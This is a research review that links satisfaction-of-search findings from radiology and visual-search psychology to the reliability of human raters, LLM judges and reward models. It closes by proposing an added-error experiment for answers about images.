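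Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of label errors and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Random errors can still do harm. One Qwen model scored 72.0% on a math test after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% without flips, while a Llama model collapsed with 30% flipped. Gupta and Joshi also note that multimodal models differ widely in how much label corruption they tolerate.

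### Personal differences may be preferences

Treating the reader-by-case component as error assumes that every answer has one correct score. This is often untrue for matters of taste. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the example of level of detail. If half of a product's users want detail and half want brevity, averaging their scores produces a reliable label that may not match what either group wants.

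Statistics alone can't distinguish a rater's error from a real difference in judgment. Repeated ratings show whether a difference is stable, but errors can be stable too, as when a rater consistently mistakes green for brown. It helps to check whether the differences follow a pattern, such as one group of raters always favoring shorter answers, and whether they remain after everyone agrees on the facts in the image. Differences that pass both checks are probably better kept as separate labels than averaged.

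Asking raters to justify their choices may not help much. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of text responses and explain their choices, but secretly swapped in the rejected response in 200 trials. The raters failed to report the swap 91% of the time, and some praised qualities of the response they had rejected. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of a firm preference, though the study does not prove that the original choices were arbitrary, because the raters could no longer see the two responses side by side.

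### Reliable ratings can still be wrong

*Reliability* is how consistently a set of ratings distinguishes between cases, and *validity* is whether the ratings measure what the investigator intends. An error that all readers share doesn't cause disagreement, and if it raises every score equally, it changes only the overall average. An investigator who looked only at agreement could therefore miss most of the leniency that explanations caused in JUPE's judges.

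If the error varies between cases, it becomes part of the case component and makes the ratings look more reliable. In the invented example, suppose 0.20 of the case component of 0.50 comes from a preference for long answers that all raters share and that is unrelated to quality. Three raters still have a relative reliability of 0.79, but quality accounts for only 47% of the variance in their average scores. With a hundred raters, reliability rises to 0.99, but the share due to quality rises only to 60%. Panels of models may be especially prone to this problem. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a study in which nine leading judge models made such similar errors that the panel counted as only about two independent votes.

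Choi and colleagues found that the judges' scores on image tasks were reliable but had almost no correlation with human ratings. Their reliability index was 0.80 to 0.96, higher than for most of the text tasks. Noise in the human ratings would lower the correlation but is unlikely to reduce a strong one to nearly zero, so the judges may have been measuring something other than what the people were rating. The finer scale used for the image tasks may have raised the reliability index. When the researchers changed a text task from a three-point scale to a five-point one, GPT-4o's reliability for naturalness rose from 0.57 to 0.95.

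Low reliability can be just as misleading when the cases are too alike. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026), the reliability of ratings on one safety measure was only 0.60 because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum.

In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) tested how well reliability statistics describe an LLM judge. Zhu built 210 short science answers from known correct and incorrect parts, so the correct verdict on each item of a ten-item checklist was known. Claude Haiku 4.5 returned usable verdicts on 180 of the answers and was wrong on 4.7% of the checklist items. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a judge that made no mistakes would have received almost the same score.

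The close match was partly luck. Independent errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.47, but the judge's errors clustered by question, which raised it. The simulations are stronger evidence for the argument. With the error rate fixed at 4.7%, changing how much the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. On suitably different sets of answers, a judge with a 10% error rate and one with a 20% error rate had nearly equal coefficients, 0.451 and 0.457.

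Zhu therefore recommends also calculating any reliability coefficient on correct labels for at least a subset of cases, and reporting the judge's false acceptances and false rejections separately. For Haiku, these rates were 10.4% and 0.1%, so almost all its errors were false acceptances. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer would know which items to rewrite first.

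## Satisfaction of search in radiology

Radiologists sometimes report one abnormality on an X-ray but miss another that they would have reported if it had been alone. This effect is called *satisfaction of search*. The name comes from an explanation that Tuddenham and Smith proposed in the 1960s, that a reader who has found something wrong is satisfied and stops looking. Later experiments mostly contradict this explanation. In a 2015 experiment, for example, radiologists looked at chest X-rays for just as long when investigators had added an abnormality, but were more reluctant to report other abnormalities.

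### How it differs from similar errors

The satisfaction-of-search effect is the difference between two detection rates for the same abnormality. If radiologists report a broken rib 60% of the time when it is the only abnormality on an X-ray, and 50% of the time when the same X-ray also shows a lung nodule, the effect is 10 percentage points. The broken rib is the *native* abnormality, whose detection the investigator measures, and the nodule is the *added* one. Psychologists study the same effect in people searching for letters or weapons on a screen and call it a *subsequent search miss*. They usually count only trials in which the person found the other target first.

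A single missed abnormality can't establish satisfaction of search, because the reader might have missed it even without the other findings. In *Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology*, Taylor (2017) describes a seven-year-old boy whose elbow X-rays showed two subtle fractures and a dislocation. The radiologist found the fractures but missed the dislocation. *Case discussions of missed traumatic fractures on computed tomography scans* suggests that air trapped in one patient's tissues may have distracted a doctor from broken ribs. Satisfaction of search may explain both misses, but people also miss targets that are alone and clearly visible. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that observers searching for a T among Ls miss 5–10% of the targets, and they cite evidence that these misses are largely random. Other misses, which Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026)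 call deterministic errors in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, recur when the same person sees the same display again, because something about the scene or the target makes the target hard to find.

*Inattentional blindness*, one of several other errors that resemble satisfaction of search, is a failure to notice something plainly visible because attention is on another task. Taylor describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists looked for nodules in CT scans. More than 80% failed to notice an image of a gorilla in the last scan, although it was 48 times the size of an average nodule and most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Inattentional blindness can happen whether or not the reader has found a nodule.

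*Premature closure* is settling on a diagnosis too early. For example, a radiologist may see a shadow in the lung, decide it is pneumonia and never consider cancer. In this case, the radiologist has noticed the abnormality but misinterpreted it.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An airport screener who hasn't seen a gun for months may miss one in a bag that contains nothing else suspicious. One proposed reason is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything.

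*Automation bias* is excessive reliance on a computer's advice, as when a radiologist passes over a tumor because the software didn't mark it. The missing mark can cause this error whether or not the image contains a second abnormality.

### Adding a nodule to the same X-ray

Ordinary cases with several abnormalities can make the effect look larger than it is, because readers tend to find the easiest abnormality first. Taylor cites a study of bone X-rays in which radiologists detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. If an X-ray shows one obvious fracture and one subtle one, the first finding will usually be the obvious one, so the detection rate for second findings will be lower even if finding one fracture doesn't affect finding the other.

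In *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990) compared how well radiologists detected the same abnormality with and without a second one present. They took chest X-rays and made a copy of each with a simulated lung nodule added. The nodule never overlapped the native abnormality (the one already in the X-ray), which was physically identical in both versions. Radiologists read both versions, and the investigators scored only responses about native abnormalities, so readers got no credit for finding the nodule.

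With this scoring, the simulated nodules don't have to be perfectly realistic. A simulated nodule may have sharper edges than a real one and so be easier to find, but that doesn't directly affect the score. It could still change the size of the effect if a conspicuous nodule is more distracting than a faint one.

The area under the ROC curve for native abnormalities fell when the nodules were present (t = 2.364, p = 0.025), as did a second measure of accuracy (t = 2.648, p = 0.017). These p-values match one-sided tests with seven degrees of freedom. Two-sided tests would have given about 0.050 and 0.033, so the 1990 result is weaker than it appears from the published p-values. When the investigators pooled the readers' responses into a single curve, the fall in its area was not significant (p = 0.080).

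### Do readers stop looking?

*Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) timed ten observers to test whether finding a nodule makes radiologists stop searching, which would shorten the time they spend on X-rays that contain one. In a typical inspection of 46 seconds, observers found the simulated nodule at 18 seconds and the native abnormality at 25 seconds, and made false reports at 33 seconds. They spent the same total time on X-rays with zero, one or two abnormalities, and adding a nodule didn't change how long they took to find the native abnormality. When these data were combined with those of an earlier experiment, accuracy was again lower with nodules. The investigators noted that interrupting observers to record the times also lowered their accuracy.

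Not all the evidence on viewing time agrees. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews an experiment by Samuel and colleagues in which radiologists spent less time on chest X-rays with several abnormalities than on those with one. But the radiologists had at most 30 seconds per image and ran out of time on more than 80% of trials, so it is hard to tell when they would have stopped on their own.

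Readers who search for the full time might still miss other abnormalities because they spend that time looking at the nodule. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998), in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists as they read ten chest X-rays with and without a nodule. Readers detected fewer native abnormalities when the nodule was present. Yet they looked at the ones they missed for an average of 9.4 seconds, about as long as they spent, before reporting, on the ones they detected without a nodule (9.5 seconds). Among missed abnormalities, the averages were 7.80 seconds with a nodule and 7.45 without.

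Lack of looking therefore did not explain why readers missed abnormalities. However, only one of the ten X-rays had no native abnormality and could be used to measure false alarms, so the experiment could hardly show whether nodules made native abnormalities harder to recognize or only made readers stricter about reporting them.

Researchers can also separate recognition from decision by asking readers what they are thinking. In *Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (2000) had 20 observers read 58 chest X-rays, half of them with native abnormalities, and describe aloud the features and regions they were considering. The observers separately listed what they would put in a report. An observer who mentioned a suspicious feature but left it out of the report probably made a decision error, while one who never mentioned it probably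 failed to recognize it.

Most of the misses that the investigators attributed to satisfaction of search looked like failures of recognition. This evidence is indirect, because readers may not mention everything they notice. Adding nodules also did not reduce ROC area in this experiment, so there was little effect to explain. The investigators suggested that describing their thinking aloud had made the readers more systematic and so protected them from the effect. Later experiments make this less convincing, because ROC area also stayed the same when readers did not describe their thinking.

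### Minor and severe injuries

*Satisfaction of Search in Multitrauma Patients* (Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, 2007) did not find that serious injuries do the most harm to further search, although the early-stopping explanation suggests they should, since a serious injury gives the reader a good explanation of the patient's condition. The investigators assembled 70 simulated accident patients, each with images of three parts of the body. The images of the first part either contained a fracture or did not, and the investigators measured how well readers detected subtle fractures in the other two.

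Twelve radiology readers detected substantially fewer of the subtle fractures when the added fractures were minor breaks in the arms or legs (P < .01). When the added fractures were dangerous ones in the neck or pelvis, neither 12 other radiology readers nor 17 orthopedic readers showed a similar effect. The investigators included orthopedic readers because they have a more direct role in patient care.

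Perhaps a dangerous fracture alerts readers to possible further injuries. But the severe fractures usually appeared on CT scans, so the type of image may have mattered as well as the severity. The two groups also had different readers. A significant effect in only one group does not by itself show that the effects differ.

### From lost accuracy to reluctance

In *Satisfaction of Search from Detection of Pulmonary Nodules in Computed Tomography*, Caldwell, Ellingson and colleagues (2013) had 18 residents and fellows read 70 chest CT scans with and without added nodules. Half of the scans had subtle native abnormalities and half had none. In a second experiment, 14 other residents and fellows read a set that included more conspicuous abnormalities. In both experiments, readers missed more native abnormalities when nodules were present, but they also made fewer false reports. ROC area did not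 change, so the nodules seemed to have made readers more reluctant to report abnormalities rather than less able to tell normal from abnormal.

Readers also spent less time on the parts of the scan that contained no abnormality. Less searching can look much like a stricter threshold, because a reader who skips part of an image has fewer false alarms as well as fewer hits. Suppose a reader has a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, then skips regions that would have produced a fifth of each. The rates fall to 48% and 16%, but discriminability (d') falls only from 1.09 to 0.94, a drop that a small experiment could easily miss.

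*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) is a replication on digital chest X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 X-rays with and without a simulated nodule. Half of the X-rays had other abnormalities, such as rib fractures, aneurysms and collapsed lungs. Adding nodules again made readers much more reluctant to report the other abnormalities (P < .001), but it did not change accuracy (P = .93) or inspection time (P = .58).

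The investigators also reanalyzed data from film experiments of 1990 and 2000. Along with the fall in accuracy, they found a threshold shift that they had not recognized at the time. The table gives average rates at the strictest and most lenient thresholds available from readers' confidence ratings. A false alarm here is a report of something other than a nodule on an X-ray with no native abnormality.

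| Experiments | Threshold | Hit rate without nodule | Hit rate with nodule | False-alarm rate without nodule | False-alarm rate with nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | Strictest | 44.3% | 38.9% | 4.3% | 5.3% |
| Film, 1990 and 2000 | Most lenient | 59.7% | 51.9% | 32.8% | 24.7% |
| Digital, 2015 | Strictest | 22.5% | 18.6% | 5.6% | 3.3% |
| Digital, 2015 | Most lenient | 46.7% | 39.5% | 17.4% | 11.6% |

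In the film experiments, readers' hit rate at the strictest threshold fell but their false-alarm rate did not, so their accuracy dropped, with d' calculated from these averages falling from 1.57 to 1.33. At the most lenient threshold, both rates fell and d' hardly changed. In 2015, both rates fell at both thresholds, and d' did not fall at either.

The count of false alarms can fall when an X-ray contains a real nodule, even if the reader's threshold hasn't changed. Some false alarms on a normal X-ray are reports of nodules that aren't there, and once a real nodule is present, the reader may report that instead. The false-alarm rates in the table exclude reports of nodules for this reason, and they still fell.

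For at least some radiologists, satisfaction of search therefore means becoming more reluctant to report further abnormalities. The original explanation was that they stop searching. In 2015 they searched as long as before and could separate normal from abnormal X-rays about as well, but they needed more evidence before reporting anything besides the nodule. Averaged over the range of thresholds, their hit rate fell by 5.6 percentage points and their false alarm rate fell by 4.0 points. The drop in false alarms may matter to patients, since a false report can lead to an unnecessary biopsy.

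At a false-alarm rate of 10%, readers' hit rates were 32.9% without nodules and 32.6% with them (P = .93). The test statistics imply a 95% interval of roughly seven points on either side of that difference, so the study could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy. The evidence for the threshold shift is much stronger.

It is also unclear why the loss of accuracy disappeared. Berbaum and colleagues suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible, since digital images had replaced film and CT had become more common. But even without nodules, hit rates in 2015 were far lower than in the film experiments, so the experiments must also have differed in other ways, such as case difficulty or the readers' general caution.

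Other experiments confirm that the reluctance persists. In *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, Krupinski, Berbaum and colleagues tested 20 radiologists near the end of a working day. Adamo and colleagues list the result, like the 2015 one, as a threshold shift. When Berbaum had readers go through a checklist aloud in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*, nodules still made them substantially more reluctant to report other abnormalities (P < .001).

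Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, gave readers software prompts that marked every nodule and nothing else. The prompts did not prevent satisfaction of search, and the size of the effect did not differ significantly from that in earlier experiments without prompts (P = .52). Readers were somewhat stricter about calling something abnormal than in those experiments (P = .052), possibly because automation bias added to satisfaction of search and they looked less for abnormalities that the software did not mark.

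### Explanations from psychology

Psychologists reproduced the effect with undergraduates searching for letters, so it doesn't depend on medical training or anything peculiar to X-rays. In a typical experiment, people look for Ts among shapes that resemble Ls. Each display may contain a dark T, a faint T, both or neither, and people click on each T they find before pressing a button to finish. They are less likely to find a faint T when the display also contains a dark one.

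These experiments give some support to the idea that people miss targets because they stop searching early. Adamo and colleagues describe one in which people who searched for less time after finding the first target were more likely to miss another, even after researchers controlled for sustained attention. In another, people who expected a second target searched longer. But eye tracking showed that people rarely stop immediately after the first target. The correlations also don't show that stopping early caused the misses, because people who search briefly may differ in other ways.

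The *perceptual set* explanation is that finding one target prepares people to look for similar ones, which makes them more likely to miss something different. Data from Airport Scanner, a mobile game in which players search luggage for nearly 100 kinds of forbidden item, support this. Players missed fewer second items when the two had the same color or belonged to the same category, such as a gun and bullets, and fewest when the items were identical. Since they still missed some identical items, similarity can't be the whole explanation. The 2007 trauma results also fit the perceptual set explanation poorly, because a minor fracture probably looks more like another subtle fracture than a severe pelvic injury does, yet only the minor fractures reduced detection.

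A third possibility is that the first target uses up attention or *working memory*, the limited store that briefly holds information in mind. In one experiment, people missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared after they found it. Cain, Biggs and colleagues ended the search when a person found a target, then showed the same display later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as they found targets that had always been alone. Airport security screeners also missed fewer second targets with repeated displays. This fits the memory explanation, but starting a new search also lets people expect a target again and may reset their threshold.

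Attention also seems to lapse briefly after a person finds a target. People were more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it about 200 to 500 milliseconds after they looked at the first. Clutter around a target did not affect detection when there was only one target, but it did when the person had already found another. Both results suggest that finding the first target leaves less attention for the next.

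Adamo and colleagues combine these explanations in their *attentional template* theory. They propose that people hold the first target in working memory as a pattern for what to look for next. The pattern helps them find similar targets but takes up resources they need to recognize different ones. As the pattern fades, they should get better at finding dissimilar targets. This would explain both why similar targets are easier to find and why searching longer helps.

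The theory was largely untested in 2021, but researchers have since designed experiments around its prediction about similarity. *Assessing satisfaction of search in virtual mammograms for experienced and novice searchers* (Adamo, Roque and colleagues, 2023) used simulated breasts with up to two inserted lesions each, which let the researchers vary how alike the lesions were. They tested people with experience of breast imaging and undergraduates without it. *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* (Adamo and Schmidt, 2024) also compared similar and dissimilar targets.

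These explanations mostly concern how people find and recognize targets, but the radiologists in the 2015 study became less willing to report them. Expectation might explain this, since many patients have only one abnormality and a radiologist who has found a nodule may reasonably want stronger evidence before reporting another. In the experiment, however, a nodule didn't make other abnormalities less likely, because the investigators added nodules to both normal and abnormal X-rays.

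### The dispute over measurement

The apparent size of the effect depends on the comparison. Adamo and colleagues compared four methods on one set of data from the T and L task. Effect size in the table is Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences.

| Rate at which people find the faint T when there is also a dark one | Comparison rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
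| When they find the dark T at any time | Faint T alone | 0.93 |
| When they find the dark T first | Faint T alone | 1.63 |
| When they find the dark T first | Faint T alone in matching displays | 1.50 |
| When they find the dark T first | Rate expected if finding one has no influence on finding the other | 0.95 |

Requiring that people find the dark T first exaggerates the effect, though it seems sensible because every explanation concerns what happens after a discovery. Suppose 100 displays each contain both targets, and people find the dark T 90% of the time and the faint T 60% of the time, with neither affecting the other. They find both in 54 displays, only the dark one in 36, only the faint one in 6, and neither in 4. If they find the dark T first in 36 of the 54 displays where they find both, then they find it first in 72 displays, including the 36 where they find only the dark one.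 They go on to find the faint T in half of those 72. Because people find a faint T 60% of the time when it is alone, this 50% rate looks like a 10-point effect even though finding the dark T had no influence.

The bias arises because the method discards displays in which people find the faint T first, all of which are successes. Matching displays reduce the problem when some displays are harder than others, but in this example every display is equally hard and the bias remains. Becker and colleagues therefore proposed calculating the rate that would occur if people found the two targets independently:

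expected rate = a × s / (a × s + 1 − a)

*a* is how often people find the faint T when both targets are present, and *s* is the share of trials in which they find the faint T second, out of those in which they find both. In the example, *a* is 0.6 and *s* is 2/3, which gives 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The expected and observed rates match, so the method correctly shows no effect.

Biggs (2017), in *Getting satisfied with “satisfaction of search”*, compares other measures. One divides the loss in detection by how often people find the target when it appears alone. A 10-point fall is then a loss of about 11% for a target that people normally find 95% of the time, but 29% for one that they find 35% of the time. Another measure multiplies the two targets' detection rates. If people find target A 80% of the time and target B 50% of the time, the expected rate for B after A is 40%. However, this is the chance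 of finding both targets in a display. If the targets had no influence on each other, people who had already found A would still find B 50% of the time, so comparing their actual rate with 40% would hide part of a real effect.

An added target could make another harder to find just by being present, even if the person never finds the added one. Adamo and colleagues call this a *mere presence effect*. Becker and colleagues' method does not count it, because the effect lowers *a* and therefore also the expected rate. Radiology's added-nodule design does count it, but can't separate it from the effect of finding the nodule, because the usual analysis ignores the order in which readers find things.

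Most of the psychologists' measures also use only hit rates, so they can't distinguish a failure to recognize the second target from a reluctance to report it. An experiment that separated all of these possibilities would need matched images, confidence ratings, enough images without native abnormalities to measure false alarms, and a record of what readers found first.

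## Testing raters and reward models for missed second errors

A rater who has noticed that an answer mentions a hand dryer that isn't in the image may be less likely to notice, or to report, that the answer also gives the wrong number of mirrors. Nobody seems to have run a matched experiment like radiology's added-nodule studies on human raters or reward models that judge answers about images. The closest evidence comes from tasks such as counting letters, reviewing code and checking translations.

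### Counting letters

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, tested for the effect in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, two of the strongest models available in June 2026. Each model was asked to count the Ts in 300 displays containing one to four black Ts among black Ls. A model that overlooked further Ts after finding one would report too few. Claude gave the exact count for 96.7% of the displays (about ten mistakes) and GPT-5.5 for 99.3% (about two mistakes). Neither model tended to undercount, even with more Ts or more letters. GPT-5.5 used more reasoning on more crowded displays, with over a thousand tokens per trial on the most crowded ones.

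The result is reassuring about counting, but the task was too easy to be a good test of whether finding one target makes a model miss another. The Ts were identical, and people miss the fewest second targets when the two are alike. The question also told the models to expect several Ts. The models found nearly every T, so finding one could rarely have made them miss another. Psychologists usually make the second target faint.

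Wick's displays also had at most four targets. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (Campbell, Rane and colleagues, 2024) found that older models counted up to five objects well and did much worse with six or more. Newer models may have a higher limit, but displays with so few targets would not reveal it.

The experiment doesn't test whether a judge of a long response would catch a subtle error after an obvious one. It also doesn't compare models with people, since Wick collected no human data and drew the expected human pattern only as an illustration. There is much more to miss in detailed photographs. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 300 questions about tiny details in crowded scenes such as streets and bookcases. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 56% correctly when it could zoom in, and a majority vote of human annotators got 63%. Each question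 concerns a single detail, though, so the benchmark can't show whether finding one detail makes another easier to miss.

### Several errors in one text

Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation*, compared how many errors judge models and radiologists found in the same written reports. The judges worked from a correct reference report and did not see the scans. Most judges counted too many errors when the radiologists had found fewer than six, and too few when the radiologists had found more.

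This looks like satisfaction of search, but a judge with a constant detection rate would produce the same pattern. Suppose a judge detects 70% of the errors in any report and also reports an average of 1.8 errors that aren't there. On average, it will report 3.2 errors when there are two, 6 when there are six, and 8.8 when there are ten. It undercounts errors in the worst reports even though no error makes another harder to find.

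Bologna and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 introduce one, two or three errors of a single type into correct reports. The judges found most of the invented findings, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report lacked more than one. They may have overlooked the second omission because of the first, or they may have missed a fixed share of all omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) also reports that judges of clinical notes miss omissions more often than false statements. An experiment on second errors should therefore analyze omissions and invented findings separately.

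Code review provides data on people. In *First Come First Served* (2022), 106 participants reviewed a code change with two unrelated bugs in different files:

| | Found the missing "break" | Missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Found the unchecked condition | 26 | 26 |
| Missed the unchecked condition | 24 | 30 |

Half of the reviewers who found the unchecked condition also found the missing "break", compared with 44% of those who didn't. Reviewers who found one bug were therefore not more likely to miss the other. But careful reviewers tend to find more of both, which could mask a real effect, and no version of the code contained only one bug for comparison.

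The order of the files mattered more. Reviewers found the unchecked condition 61% of the time when its file came first and 36% when it came last. They found the missing "break" 52% and 43% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) reports that in real projects, too, more bugs escape review in files that come later in a code change. An investigator who always put the obvious error before the subtle one could mistake this position effect for satisfaction of search.

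People also miss many errors when they are supposed to mark every one. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) had professional translators mark the errors in machine translations and later revise their own marks. The translators deleted about a tenth of their original marks and added new ones equal to 30% of the original number for Chinese–English and 41% for English–German. Between a quarter and a third of the errors on their final lists were therefore missing from their first lists. The translators may have missed some of these because of other errors nearby, but the study did not include versions of the translations with only one error for comparison.

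### Rules and payments that stop at one error

Rating instructions cause some missed errors. A rule to stop at the first error makes sense for a mathematical proof, where every later step may depend on the wrong one. Errors in an image description are mostly independent, since a wrong number of mirrors doesn't make the number of sinks wrong. Under a first-error rule, a description with one error gets the same label as a description with five, so those labels don't train a reward model to score them differently. A cap on the number of marks causes the same problem for responses with more errors than the cap allows.

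Labels collected under a first-error rule also can't show whether finding one error makes raters miss another. Raters stop marking after the first error, so the data would show an extreme satisfaction-of-search effect even if every rater had noticed the later errors too.

Scoring rules can have the same weakness. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors inserted into scientific papers, counts a model as successful if any error it reports matches a true one. This works for testing whether a model can find a particular flaw, but it is a poor measure of how completely the model checks a text.

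Payment can also discourage raters from looking for a second error. For *DetailVerifyBench*, a benchmark of errors in long image captions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid an annotation company 17 yuan for each caption that contained errors and 12 yuan for each correct one. The higher rate was meant to encourage careful checking, but it added nothing for errors found after the first. Cross-checks between annotators and a 97% acceptance threshold for each batch presumably offset some of this effect.

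*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) requires annotators to identify every error in a caption and explain how to fix it. A model then uses this critique to correct the caption, so an error left out of the critique is likely to remain in the new version, where someone can notice it.

### Checkers who start from a model's list

Developers often give human checkers a list of errors that a model has already found. The checkers might then search less for others.

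Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, inserted 48 problems into 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the inserted problems. Those who started from a ChatGPT review also reported a median of 50%, although the ChatGPT reviews already listed 42% on average. If developers had searched as usual, and their misses had been independent of ChatGPT's, they would have reported about 71%:

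1 − (1 − 0.42) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.71

Some problems are probably hard for both people and models, so the realistic expectation is lower. But the developers with a ChatGPT review also commented on fewer distinct lines of code, 371 versus 484, and mostly kept to the places the review mentioned. The review seems to have replaced part of their own search. With only 24 reviews in each condition, the size of the effect is uncertain.

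*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) reports similar behavior among contractors who reviewed code with a critique from OpenAI's CriticGPT already filled in. The contractors often deleted the model's comments but less often added their own. Their critiques were more comprehensive than those of people working alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's. They helped mainly by removing some of the nonexistent bugs that CriticGPT had reported.

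Evidence from translation suggests the opposite. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) planted garbled phrases in some translations, such as "the meeting squirrels are never". Raters who saw a model's marks on other suspected errors, but never on the garbled phrase, marked the phrase 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters who started with no marks. The model's marks may have made raters more alert, or shown them how readily to mark errors. Garbled phrases are also much easier to notice than plausible but wrong details.

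Raters gave the garbled version a lower overall score than the intact one 76% of the time when they saw the model's marks and 86% of the time when they didn't. The average drop in score was 23 points with the marks and 27 without. Raters noticed the garbled phrase more often with the marks, but an investigator who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the marks made raters overlook it.

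Raters' attitudes toward AI may also affect how many errors they miss. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people had a weak tendency to underreport errors in AI-generated labels, and that those with a more favorable view of AI left more errors uncorrected. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the model's list only after they have finished their own search. Raters of answers about images could work the same way, although this would save less time.

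### An added-error test

The radiology design can be adapted directly. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) already tests judges on paired correct and faulty versions of an AI agent's actions. The proposed experiment adds a second error to each version, so every image has four responses. For the restroom photo, which shows three mirrors, they could be:

| Version | Number of mirrors | Setting |
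|---|---|---|
| Correct | "three mirrors" | "a public restroom" |
| Native error only | "four mirrors" | "a public restroom" |
| Added error only | "three mirrors" | "a public swimming pool" |
| Both errors | "four mirrors" | "a public swimming pool" |

As in the X-ray experiments, only detections of the native error are scored, which here is the wrong number of mirrors. The added error replaces a correct detail so that the responses stay about equally long. Half of the responses should describe the setting after the mirrors, because readers may check later sentences less carefully.

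Readers shouldn't get a direct question about the mirrors, since it would prompt them to check. They could first mark anything that seems wrong, then rate every sentence from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error. The analysis uses only the rating of the sentence about mirrors. If a reader rates that sentence high but did not mark it earlier, they could recognize the error when prompted to check, so the earlier failure would be in searching or reporting.

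The versions without the native error supply the false-alarm rate, which is needed to calculate discriminability (d') and the criterion (c). Suppose that a wrong number of mirrors gets a rating above 50 in 70% of responses without the added error, but in only 58% of responses with it. Two invented outcomes show why the false alarms matter:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
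| Without added error | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| With added error, outcome A | 58% | 12% | 1.38 | 0.49 |
| With added error, outcome B | 58% | 20% | 1.04 | 0.32 |

In outcome A, readers only become more reluctant to call a count wrong, as radiologists did in 2015. In outcome B, they become worse at telling right counts from wrong ones. The graded ratings can also be used to compare ROC curves.

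The effect could also go the other way. In ordinary use, an answer that mistakes a restroom for a swimming pool probably contains other mistakes, so a sensible reader might be more suspicious of the rest, which would raise both hits and false alarms. The investigator should therefore test for a change in either direction, and make the native error equally common in answers with and without the added error.

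Each human rater should see only one version of the response per image, because a person who saw two could spot the difference. Four groups of raters can together cover all four versions. A judge model can rate all four versions in separate contexts. A human rater who judges 200 images sees 50 in each version, and the change in that rater's hit rate has a standard error of more than nine percentage points. Detecting a 12-point fall therefore requires a panel of raters. A multi-reader multi-case analysis can test whether the fall would extend to other raters and images.

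Native errors should preferably come from real model outputs. DetailVerifyBench has captions with real errors by Gemini 3 Pro and corrected captions into which another model inserted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an F1 score of 0.66 for locating the inserted errors but only 0.12 for the real ones. (F1 combines the share of marked words that are wrong with the share of wrong words that the model marked.) Models ranked similarly on both sets, so inserted errors may be good enough for comparing judges, but they would greatly overstate how often judges catch real mistakes.

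The benchmark's corrected captions also make the experiment easier to build. Captions of movie frames average about three errors each. An investigator could leave one real error in place, correct the others, and insert an obvious error in half the copies.

### Reward gaps and saturating scores

A scalar reward model returns one number for the whole response, so it can't rate the native error separately. The investigator can instead calculate how much the native error lowers the score:

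gap without added error = score(correct) − score(native error only)

gap with added error = score(added error only) − score(both errors)

A smaller gap with the added error might mean that the model overlooked the number of mirrors, or that the score was already too low to fall much further.

Suppose a model starts with a quality value of 2 for the correct response, subtracts 1 for the wrong number of mirrors and 4 for the swimming pool, and converts the total *q* into a score of 1 / (1 + e^−q). The correct response scores 0.88 and the response with only the mirror error scores 0.73, a gap of 0.15. Adding the swimming pool to both responses lowers the scores to 0.12 and 0.05, a gap of 0.07. The gap roughly halves even though the model subtracts 1 for the mirrors in both cases.

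Here the investigator could undo the conversion with ln[score / (1 − score)] and recover a gap of 1 both times. Unbounded reward model scores can also flatten out, but there is no known formula to reverse this. In Bradley–Terry training, a response that scores 4 points below its rival has less than a 2% chance of winning, so lowering its score further hardly improves the training loss. Training therefore does little to separate bad responses from worse ones if both kinds appear mostly in pairs with good responses.

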